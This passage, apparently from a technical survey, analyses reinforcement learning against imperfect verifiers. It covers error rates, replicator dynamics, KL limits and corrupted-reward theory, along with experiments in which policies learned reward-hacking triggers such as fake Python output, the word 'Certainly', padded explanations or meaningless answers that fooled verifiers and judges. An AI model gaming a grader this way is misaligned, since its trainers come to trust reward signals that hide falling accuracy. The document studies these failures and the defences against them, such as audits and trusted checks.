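The second term pulls the policy toward wrong answers that pass. In the largest-number task, it increases the share of wrong programs that start the running maximum at zero. Its weight is 1 − p, so it matters most on hard prompts. The third term pushes the policy away from right answers that fail. If a string comparison accepts 1/2 but rejects 0.5, this term trains the policy to write 1/2, which is usually harmless.

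The backward correction doesn't remove either term. Suppose someone measures both rates exactly for the current policy and uses (r~ − ρ+)/J as the reward. The expected gradient is then

∇p + [(1 − p)·∇ρ+ − p·∇ρ−]/J

The correction restores the first term to its clean value, but it also divides the other two terms by J. At J = 0.5, this doubles the pull toward wrong answers that pass. The correction lengthens the whole gradient without changing its direction, which is as misleading as before.

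El Mansouri and colleagues propose estimating the rates during training as future work. This would make the formula above exact but wouldn't remove its second part. Removing that part would require knowing how the rates change as the policy changes, and therefore which accepted responses are wrong.

### What replaces J above 0?

Without a KL penalty, the expected observed reward on a prompt is an average of a(x, y), and an average can't exceed the largest value in it. The best policy therefore puts all its probability on the responses that the verifier is most likely to accept. If the policy can choose freely on each prompt, every optimal policy is always correct under exactly one condition: **on each prompt, every most-accepted response is correct.**

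In the special case of random errors, the verifier accepts every correct response with probability 1 − ρ− and every wrong one with probability ρ+, so the condition reduces to J > 0. In general, the condition depends on neither J nor the probability of a response under the starting policy, so one very rare wrong answer can violate it.

For a deterministic verifier, where a(x, y) is always 0 or 1, the condition requires the verifier to accept at least one correct response to each prompt and no wrong ones. If it accepts both correct and wrong responses to a prompt, they get the same reward.

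### One prompt with three types of answer

Suppose the policy's answers to a prompt fall into three types:

| Type | Starting share | Acceptance probability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.30 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary wrong | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Rare wrong | 0.01 | 1 |

The starting false-positive rate is (0.69 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 1)/0.70, or 0.034, and the false-negative rate is 0.1. J is therefore 0.87, which suggests a good verifier. Yet the optimal policy gives no correct answers, because the type of answer the verifier accepts most often is wrong.

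Replicator dynamics, the standard equation for natural selection, shows how the policy could get there. Each type's share πᵢ grows in proportion to how far its acceptance probability aᵢ exceeds the policy's average ā:

dπᵢ/dt = πᵢ·(aᵢ − ā)

Each share at time t is its starting share multiplied by exp(aᵢt), with all shares then rescaled to sum to 1. One unit of t stands for many small updates.

| t | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Rare wrong | Observed reward | J |
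|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 70% | 28% | 3% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 6.5 | 93% | 1% | 6% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| 34 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.95 | −0.10 |
| 60 | 7% | 0% | 93% | 0.99 | −0.10 |

Early in training, correct answers and the rare type of wrong answer both become more common as ordinary mistakes decline. Once ordinary mistakes are nearly gone, the rare type starts to replace correct answers because the verifier accepts it slightly more often. The observed reward rises throughout, so a chart of the training reward would not show the fall in accuracy.

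Accuracy peaks exactly when J reaches 0. Under replicator dynamics, it follows

dp/dt = J·p(1 − p)

with J taken at that moment. Rad and colleagues make a similar point when they write that J gives only the instantaneous direction of learning if the rates drift. They leave a full study of drifting rates to future work.

The false-positive rate rises at a speed equal to the variance of a(x, y) among the policy's wrong answers, and the false-negative rate falls at a speed equal to the variance among its correct ones. Both variances are zero for random errors. In the example, the variance among wrong answers is only 0.014 at the start, because the rare type makes up so few of the policy's mistakes. Better accuracy accounts for 94% of the growth in observed reward at that point and none of it at the peak.

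Applying the backward correction with the starting rates only speeds this up. Accuracy falls to one half at about t = 29 instead of t = 34.

Measuring the rates afresh at every moment and dividing by the current J gives dp/dt = p(1 − p), the same speed as with a perfect verifier. The policy still follows the path in the table, however, so accuracy never exceeds 93%. It reaches this peak at about t = 3.5, where J is 0 and the correction is undefined. Just past the peak, J is negative, so the correction reverses the updates and sends the policy back. With perfect measurement, enormous updates in alternating directions would therefore hold accuracy near 93% in this example. In practice, estimates of a J so close to 0 would often have the wrong sign.

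### The same starting rates, different endings

Small changes in how often the rare type passes decide the outcome. The table gives accuracy at three times for four acceptance probabilities.

| Rare type's acceptance | t = 10 | t = 34 | t = 100 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 50% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 85% | 17% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.8 | 99% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100% |

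When the verifier accepts the rare type at a rate of 0.9, the same rate as correct answers, the ratio between them stays at its starting value of 1 to 30. Below 0.9 the policy recovers. At 0.8, for example, the rare type's share doubles to about 2% and then shrinks toward zero. These outcomes resemble the collapse, plateau and delay that *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* found in training. J starts at 0.87 in all four rows, so measuring it before training wouldn't distinguish them.

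If the bad answer's starting share were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, accuracy would fall to a half at t = 126 instead of t = 34. Making the answer 10,000 times rarer would therefore delay the fall less than fourfold. However, the equation assumes an infinitely large sample, and a real run might never produce an answer that rare.

A deterministic verifier with the same starting error rates can lead to yet another result. Suppose it always accepts 90% of the correct answers and 3.4% of the wrong ones, and always rejects the rest. Replicator dynamics then removes every rejected answer and keeps the accepted ones in their original proportions. Final accuracy equals the initial share of correct answers among the accepted ones, which is 0.27/0.294, or 92%. With random errors at the same rates, accuracy would approach 100%.

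This ceiling is much lower on hard prompts. With the same error rates and a starting success probability of 2%, only 35% of accepted answers are correct, so accuracy would level off at 35%.

### Does the training method matter?

Replicator dynamics is an idealization. Rad and colleagues derive it as the small-step limit of a method that penalizes each update for its KL distance from the current policy. In their equations for GRPO without that penalty, a type's growth also depends on how common it is.

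The best policy is the same in both cases, but the time needed to reach it can be very different. If each of the three types has its own adjustable score, as in the equations of Rad and colleagues, the rare type at first becomes less common relative to the correct answers. Without the division by a standard deviation, it takes over only after more than 20,000 units of time. A run of ordinary length would end near its best accuracy, so nobody would notice that the optimum was wrong.

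When the verifier always accepts several types, GRPO settles on the one that was most common at the start, whether or not it is correct. This extends the earlier result, which described the same outcome among correct methods.

Moya and colleagues give a more general formula for plain gradient training with a verifier that accepts every correct answer. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of three groups: correct answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers. The share q grows when

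(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q·|s_H − s_G|² > 0

The first term, leakage, measures whether changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor accepted wrong answers over correct ones. It can be positive or negative. The second term, hack bias, is never negative and grows with q, so an increase in accepted wrong answers can lead to further increases.

In the simplest example, with one adjustable score per group, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q. Accepted wrong answers therefore gain on correct ones only if more than half of the answers the verifier accepts are already wrong.

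A language model has no separate score for each type of answer. Its parameters affect many answers at once, so the leakage term could be positive. If a judge favors confident writing, for instance, a policy that learns to finish its solutions confidently might produce more correct answers and even more persuasive wrong ones. Moya and colleagues caution that neural policies may not behave like their simple example.

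Accuracy doesn't always fall when q grows, because the policy may also be getting more answers accepted. It falls only when the loss from the growing share of mistakes outweighs the gain from the extra acceptances. Moya and colleagues prove that reward rises while accuracy falls over some part of training if and only if the loss outweighs the gain at some moment.

### What does a KL limit buy?

Under a KL penalty with weight β, the best policy is again the starting policy reweighted, here by exp(a(x, y)/β). This is the replicator solution at t = 1/β, so the earlier table also describes the optimum under a penalty. In the three-type example, accuracy is highest, at 93%, when β is about 0.15. It falls to 80% at β = 0.05, 50% at 0.029, and 0.1% at 0.01.

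When the verifier accepts a wrong answer at a higher rate than any other answer, lowering the penalty coefficient β raises true accuracy only up to a point and then reduces it, unlike with random errors. Finding that point requires measuring true accuracy, because the observed reward keeps rising as β falls.

A limit on total KL divergence also restricts how far the policy can move toward a rare type of answer. If a set of answers has probability ε under the starting policy, the cheapest way to put all the probability on it is to keep the answers' relative proportions and discard everything else. Every remaining answer becomes 1/ε times as likely, so the cost is

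KL = ln(1/ε)

A KL budget of ln(1/ε) is enough to move all probability onto a set of answers whose starting probability is ε. This is 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when ε is 0.1%, and 4.6 nats for the rare type in the example. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives the same threshold for moving all probability onto the highest-reward answers under Rényi divergences, a family of measures related to KL.

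Under a tighter KL limit of 1 nat, the policy can raise the probability of a set of answers from 0.1% to at most 22%. But the divergence needed to move all the probability onto an answer grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, so an answer ten times as rare needs only 2.3 nats more.

Moya and colleagues derive a bound for training with a penalty of weight β instead of a fixed limit. If training starts at the reference policy and follows the exact gradient, the KL divergence never exceeds (1 − initial acceptance rate)/β. The probability of accepted wrong answers can then change by at most the square root of half that divergence. In the three-type example, this second bound is informative only if β is above 0.35, because at smaller weights it allows a change of more than 100 percentage points.

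A KL limit restricts how far the policy can move from the reference policy, but not which answers it moves toward. Suppose that on a hard prompt, correct answers start with a probability of 0.01%, and a type of wrong answer that the verifier accepts starts at 0.1%. Moving all the probability to the correct answers requires 9.2 nats, while moving it all to the accepted wrong answers requires 6.9. Under a limit of 7 nats, the policy could therefore learn to give only the accepted wrong answers, but could not learn to give only correct ones.

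Binary verdicts avoid one failure of KL penalties. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied rewards whose errors are occasionally enormous. A policy can then earn a very high average reward by very rarely producing outputs with such errors, barely increasing the KL penalty, while true quality hardly improves. They note that a bounded reward prevents this, and a verdict of 0 or 1 is bounded.

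### Why rewards alone can't settle the matter

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the most general treatment, and it predates RLVR. The paper lets the error depend in any way on the agent's state. A corruption function turns the true reward in each state into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

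They measure performance by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with the best agent that knows the truth. Their impossibility theorem states that, if any true reward and any corruption are possible, no agent's worst-case regret is less than half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image:

1. Take any true reward between 0 and 1, together with any corruption function.
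2. Replace the true reward r by 1 − r, and change the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same.
3. The agent sees identical data in both worlds, so it behaves identically.
4. Whatever it earns in one world, it fails to earn in the other, so it can't do well in both.

The robot's observations fit two possibilities. The shower may be worthless and its reward corrupt, or the shower may be truly excellent and the reward for baking cakes corrupt.

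The theorem allows every kind of corruption, which may seem too pessimistic, so Everitt and colleagues add favorable assumptions: the agent can reach any state and stay there, most states have a fairly high true reward, and only a few are corrupt. Under these assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can still have an average regret close to the maximum with as few as two corrupt states. The same is true of an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one, because it cannot tell from its data which states are corrupt.

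Moya and colleagues apply the mirror argument to verifiers. Swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" within the set of accepted answers leaves the verdicts, the updates and the training record unchanged. An adjustment that reduces accepted mistakes under one labelling reduces correct answers under the other, so no method that uses only the training record can guarantee fewer mistakes without losing correct answers. This result also applies to a KL penalty. The guarantee fails only because every labelling remains possible, and knowledge of the task can rule some out.

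### Feedback that escapes the problem

Everitt and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the agent getting information about each state's reward only while in that state. If a corrupt state produces a falsely high reward, no other observation contradicts it. They propose decoupled feedback, in which the agent can learn about one state while it is in another. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask a person there whether standing in the shower is useful.

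Suppose at most q states are corrupt, where q now counts states. The agent can then learn every state's true reward if it can observe that reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, a majority vote is always right because at most q of the observations can be false. If the agent uses the rewards it learns this way, its average regret shrinks to zero.

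Ordinary reinforcement learning satisfies neither condition if any corruption is possible, because it observes each state's reward only from that state. The same is true of a language model trained on one verifier's verdict per response. A careful human evaluation serves as a safe state. A panel of verifiers could serve as the majority, but only with a reliable limit on how many can be wrong about the same response. Such a limit is rarely available for panels of language models, because their members share many mistakes.

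*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) turns the idea into a policy-gradient method. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It executes one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and the update uses only the rated action. If the executed action tampers with the ratings by adding a fixed amount to all of them, the expected update is the same as without tampering, because the added amount is independent of the rated action. It averages out for the same reason that a constant false-positive rate does.

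This would help if running one program altered the grading of others, but not with the rare wrong type in the example, where the error comes from the answer being graded.

When richer feedback isn't available, Everitt and colleagues suggest optimizing less hard. Their quantilizing agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, rather than seeking the highest reward. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, its average regret is at most 0.06, while the agents described above can have average regret close to 1. In the three-type example, one could keep all types that pass at least half the time, in their starting proportions. Accuracy would be 97% (0.30/0.31), compared with 0% at the optimum. The method works there because correct answers far outnumber the rare type at the start.

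Moya and colleagues instead use audits that reveal whether particular accepted answers are correct. Their correction has three steps:

1. Use the audited mistakes to find the direction that most reduces the probability of accepted wrong answers.
2. Remove the part of that direction that would change the overall acceptance rate.
3. Add the remainder, with an adjustable weight, to the ordinary update.

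The acceptance rate then grows as fast as it would at that point in training without the correction. Since the verifier in their model rejects no correct answers, any probability the correction takes from accepted mistakes goes to correct answers. They prove that mistakes decrease and correct answers increase if the audits cover all the policy's mistakes and the correction outweighs the pull from the verifier's reward.

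Auditing every accepted answer would take a lot of work, but corrections based on a random sample point in the right direction on average if each mistake found is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. At an audit rate of 2%, each mistake counts fifty times, so individual corrections vary widely and some will increase the mistakes they are meant to reduce.

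## What happens in training when the policy can learn to trigger errors?

When a policy can learn to produce wrong responses that the verifier accepts, its reward can climb to the maximum while its accuracy stalls or falls to almost zero. But in an experiment with a real test suite, such errors raised the training reward by eight points and hardly changed accuracy on new problems.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

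The most controlled evidence comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, which trains models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers started with an exact checker and planted errors in it, either at random or by a rule that depends on the response. They call a response feature that sets off an error a trigger. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, sampling four responses to each of 64 new questions at every step. The table gives accuracy in percent on 500 fresh questions.

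| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX formula mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that lack this mark | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
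| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

False negatives that depended on format mostly delayed training. The models learned to avoid the rejected format and then improved as usual, although OLMo ended nine points lower when it had to include the LaTeX mark. Even a checker that rejected every correct answer in English only caused a longer delay. Its false-negative rate ρ− started near 1, so J started near 0, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to get past the language detector by repeating English words.

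False positives did more harm. With the verifier that accepted near misses, the false-positive rate ρ+ rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every response then received a reward, so nearly every advantage was zero and accuracy levelled off. The "Certainly" runs also plateaued. The models put the word in front of solutions that were mostly correct, and after that the verifier rewarded them whether or not they fixed the remaining mistakes.

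Qwen may have learned less than its plateau suggests. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6, which makes a model's choices less random, raises the untrained model's accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%. Much of the climb to 64.3% could therefore come from more consistent sampling.

Training collapsed when the trigger was "python". The models learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up output. Nothing ran the code, and the verifier accepted the response whatever number it contained. Qwen solved 86% of the questions at least once in 16 attempts before training, and 4% afterwards.

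Another comparison shows that initial error rates can be a poor guide to training results. The researchers restricted the near misses that the verifier accepted to only those above the correct answer, or only those below it. Either change lowers the initial false-positive rate and raises J, but the trained models did worse, especially OLMo. This is probably because accepting errors on only one side rewards the model for consistently overestimating or underestimating.

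The main pattern held across three random seeds, with Dr. GRPO in place of DAPO, and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Which triggers cause a collapse?

"Certainly" and "python" are both single words that guarantee a reward, so the difference must lie in the behavior that comes with them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* measures this with the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

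C(t) = average of A*(y) over the responses y that contain t

Here A* is the advantage a response would get from a perfect verifier. C(t) is positive if responses with the trigger are correct more often than other responses to the same questions, and negative if they are correct less often. The second predictor is how often the trigger appears before training.

The researchers tested both predictors on three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's initial responses. They trained one model for each of 30 phrases with positive conditional advantage and for about as many with negative conditional advantage. Four of the runs show the pattern:

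| Phrase that guarantees a reward | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases that accompanied correct work led to plateaus, whether common or rare. Those that accompanied poor work led to collapse if common but did almost no harm if rare. The model trained on "Reason step by", which is part of the prompt, ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

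The verifier was good at the start of that run, as measured by J. If 12.8% of responses contained the phrase and 16% were correct, at most about 15% of the wrong responses contained it, so J was at least about 0.85. The same model ended at 87.4% accuracy when it was trained with random false positives and a J of 0.5.

A trigger's frequency probably matters because the trigger has to spread before the policy learns to solve the task without it. A response with the trigger always earns 1, while other responses earn their success probability on average. The trigger's average extra reward is therefore the failure rate of the other responses, which is 0.8 when they succeed 20% of the time but only 0.1 when they succeed 90% of the time. In groups of four responses, a phrase with a frequency of 12.8% appears in 42% of groups, and one with a frequency of 5.9% appears in 22%.

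This edge never falls below zero, so it doesn't explain why the rare, unhelpful phrases became even rarer. The updates that made correct solutions more common probably also displaced phrases that rarely appear in them.

The two predictors are more useful for explaining a collapse than for preventing one. Calculating them requires true verdicts and a list of possible triggers, and someone who already knows a trigger can usually fix the verifier instead.

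### Triggers that work only part of the time

The researchers also lowered the rate at which wrong responses with the trigger passed, to 80% or 50%. For "Certainly" and for near misses, training improved as this rate fell. When "python" worked 80% of the time, training was much slower than with a clean verifier but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's reward, unlike the other models', first fell as if it were collapsing, began to recover around step 100, and ended below the clean level. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the trigger and learned almost as fast as with a clean verifier.

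These results fit the same calculation. If "python" responses are nearly always wrong and pass with probability q, their average reward is q. They no longer have an advantage once the other responses are correct more often than q. At q = 0.5 the policy soon reaches that point, at q = 0.8 it takes much longer, and at q = 1 it never does. For any q below 1, the verifier accepts correct answers more often than any wrong one, so the policy with the highest expected reward is again one that always answers correctly.

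Gupta and Joshi offer a different explanation, which is that a trigger that works half the time has too low a conditional advantage. But the conditional advantage defined above uses true rewards, so making the trigger less reliable doesn't change it.

A policy's initial outputs can matter as much as the verifier. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never produced the word "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect on it. However, near misses hurt it more than the base models, and its training collapsed unless the verifier accepted only errors below 0.01%. In another experiment, the verifier accepted every response containing "Certainly" but rejected anything in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it from writing the trigger, and its training was only delayed, while OLMo's collapsed completely.

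### Wrong programs that pass real tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* studies naturally occurring errors by comparing two sets of tests for the same MBPP programming tasks. The study was preregistered, with the main analyses fixed before data collection. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct was trained on 250 tasks for 400 steps, in five runs with the original tests (about three per task) and five with a stronger set (about 105 per task). The runs differed only in which tests they used.

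Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the stronger ones. On 292 held-out tasks, scored with the stronger tests, the models trained on the original tests finished 0.20 points behind those trained on the stronger tests (90% interval: 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind). The study had set 1.5 points in advance as the largest acceptable loss.

False positives made up about 15% of rewarded programs throughout training. In 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed was a false positive. Yet the policy didn't converge on particular wrong programs. In the largest recurring source of false positives, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different. Untrained models also made the same characteristic mistakes, which suggests that the tests rewarded errors the policy already made and didn't lead it to new ones.

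The experiment gave the policy little opportunity to learn anything worse. Its counts imply about 6,400 programs per run, or 800 groups of eight across 250 tasks, so the policy saw each task only about three times and wrote eight programs each time. Both kinds of training raised held-out MBPP accuracy by less than three points, so there was also little improvement to lose. A follow-up with two other small models doubled the number of steps and found no growth in exploitation, but for one of those models it would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

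### Reach and transfer

The untrained models already wrote the wrong MBPP programs, so those errors were at least as easy to reach as "python" was for OLMo. The clearer difference is that the word "python" earned a reward on every arithmetic question, whereas a program that passes weak tests on one task usually fails on the next.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this idea directly by training a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplication questions. For each question, the verifier always accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many questions shared the same accepted wrong answer.

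Their theory has a simple core. Suppose the policy gives a certain wrong answer equally often on every question, and the verifier accepts that answer on a share u of the questions. Let V be the verifier's overall acceptance rate, the same on every question. The wrong answer has an advantage of 1 − V where it passes and −V where it fails, so its average advantage is

u·(1 − V) − (1 − u)·V = u − V

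If updates on one question carry over equally to the others, the wrong answer spreads when u is above V and declines when u is below it. With V = 0.4, an answer that passes on 60% of questions spreads, while one that passes on 2% declines. V rises as the policy improves, so an answer can spread early in training and decline later. Li and colleagues caution that this analysis covers only part of the update and that their own networks don't meet its assumptions.

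At the start, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong, averaged over the questions. When the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one question, this share fell to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97.4%. When it accepted one wrong answer on all 64 questions, the share ended at an average of 16.0%, with a range of 2% to 56% across the ten runs, and accuracy ended at 84.0%. With a learning rate three times as high, the share rose in all ten runs. Giving each question its own parameters removed the effect of sharing a wrong answer, as the theory predicts.

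Li and colleagues used a network with 100,000 parameters, much smaller than a language model, and they present their account only as a possible reason why earlier studies disagree. Their account fits the two cases here if transfer includes reusing a behavior, not only a string. A near miss is a different number on each arithmetic question, but approximating works on all of them.

### Mathematics verifiers in training

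Language models used as verifiers are vulnerable in this way because one style of response may fool them on many problems. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared such verifiers with a rule-based checker by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty. In their hybrid verifiers, a language model rechecks whatever the rules reject. The first two columns show the average score on six mathematics benchmarks, each after training on a different dataset. The last shows accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, after training on general science.

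| Verifier | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules, then an untuned 1.5B model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules, then General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules, then the 1.5B model after tuning | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The mathematics scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show what happened later. Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned the last verifier to judge answers more accurately. In the DeepScaleR run, the reward it gave jumped around step 450 while the true reward, as judged by GPT-4o, fell steeply, because the policy had learned to give meaningless answers that the verifier accepted. The same divergence appeared at step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and after about 200 steps in science. Gupta and Joshi report that other policies trained against language-model judges have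 also drifted to empty or formulaic responses.

The two hybrid verifiers scored almost the same on ordinary accuracy tests, although one improved training and the other ruined it. On a fixed set of DeepScaleR responses, the hybrid with the tuned model recognised 97.3% of correct answers, and 98.3% of the answers it accepted were correct. For the hybrid with the untuned model, the figures were 96.8% and 98.6%.

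Some simple adversarial answers also fooled the untuned model more than 20% of the time, but the policy never learned to produce them. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover these answers. If so, a stronger policy might.

The paper reports more success with xVerify, a model trained to give a verdict without writing out its reasoning. During training, the reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of the reward GPT-4o gave. The paper argues that written reasoning gives a policy more to manipulate. That is plausible, but the evidence from training comes from one run, and General-Verifier improved on rule-based verification even though it writes out its reasoning.

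### Mixing in trusted verdicts

One remedy for false positives is to replace the flawed verifier with a trusted one on some training steps. In the arithmetic task, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* used the exact checker on every tenth step, which turned plateaus into delays. With the "python" trigger, training still collapsed, but slightly more slowly. Using the exact checker on every second step prevented the collapse.

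The policy usually kept producing the trigger, but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then accepted every response and contributed no gradient, so the policy learned from the trusted steps.

In principle, using a trusted verifier on even one step in ten makes correct answers the best choice, because a wrong "python" response then receives an average reward of 0.9, compared with 1 for a correct response. The collapse probably happened because the policy stopped giving correct answers before the trusted steps could reinforce them. Even a trusted verifier provides no learning signal when every response in a group is wrong, so trusted verdicts are most useful early in training.

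They also require many trusted verdicts. At 256 responses per step, checking every second step of a 500-step run takes 64,000, and checking every tenth takes 12,800. Knowing the average error rates at the start wouldn't have shown which was needed, since that depended on whether the trigger interfered with solving the task. The rates wouldn't have allowed a fix that needed fewer trusted verdicts either, because the backward correction also magnifies the pull toward wrong answers that pass. Gupta and Joshi report that nobody has tested either correction against false positives that a policy can exploit.

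### Auditing and repairing the checker

Fixing an error in a checker removes it for every policy later trained with that checker. The MBPP study's audit of programs from the untrained model flagged 77 of the 250 training tasks. On those tasks, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. An average rate across all tasks would not have shown this difference or which tests to fix.

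An audit that samples only a few programs per task can miss leaky tasks. On a few tasks that the audit had passed, more than half of the rewarded programs were false positives. The untrained model had passed the original tests at most four times in 16 attempts on each of these tasks, so the audit had few passing programs to check. Programs written during training later exposed 74 more leaky tasks.

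The choice of which errors to repair can greatly affect accuracy. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors from their multiplication verifier, and the resulting accuracy differed by up to 38 points. They recommend starting with mistakes the model repeats across many prompts. In the MBPP study, by contrast, replacing the tests altogether removed the inflated reward but raised accuracy by only 0.20 points.

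An audit can also look for errors the policy hasn't triggered yet. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes doing this before training by generating test responses and finding those that a flawed verifier accepts but a stricter one rejects. If there are none, the verifier may still have errors that the test responses didn't trigger.

For rewards that aren't simply accept or reject, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) proposes measuring how often a verifier prefers the worse of two responses. The paper's models had to name the features of a request that led an access-control program to allow or block it. One verifier checked whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, but didn't penalize irrelevant ones. It preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time. Training against it taught the model to pad its explanations, and the true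 score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 while the verifier's score was 0.940. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871.

Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the type of failure from this preference rate, the direction of the verifier's errors, and a short pilot run. They could not predict the amount of damage, which varied between setups.

### Rechecking rejections

Rechecking rejected responses addresses false negatives. In *TinyV*, Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck only the answers that Prime Verifier, their rule-based checker, had rejected. This added 6% to the cost of training. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

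Most of the first gain comes from one benchmark, which Xu and colleagues built from problems whose answers are hard to verify. Without it, Qwen2.5-7B gains 0.2 points and Qwen2.5-Math-7B gains 1.6. These figures may understate the benefit, because Prime Verifier graded the other three benchmarks and could have rejected correct answers there too.

Knowing the average error rates would not have been enough here either. Early in training, Prime Verifier rejected every response to about half of the prompts, while a more careful check rejected every response to only 35%. Dividing by J changes nothing when every response in a group is rejected, so only more accurate verdicts can recover the correct answers there.

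Rechecking can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it may add false positives. The verifier that ruined training in Huang and colleagues' experiments had this two-stage design. TinyV answers true or false without writing out its reasoning, which may make it harder to fool, but Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported.

### Monitoring true accuracy on a sample

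Moya and colleagues proved that the training record alone can't show which accepted answers are wrong, so someone has to check a sample of responses with a more reliable verifier.

Huang and colleagues did this at each checkpoint by having GPT-4o judge responses to 1,000 training questions. Its judgments agreed closely with those of two human annotators. A sample of 1,000 estimates true accuracy to within about three percentage points, which is enough to notice a steep decline like the one they saw and go back to an earlier checkpoint. It is less suited to catching an exploit that is still rare.

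Error rates measured once, before training, would not have revealed the divergence at step 450. Remeasuring them at every checkpoint on the policy's current responses would have, but that requires the same labels as monitoring accuracy directly. Both approaches also depend on the policy being unable to fool the more reliable verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a policy trained against one judge also learned to fool the stronger judge used as the standard.
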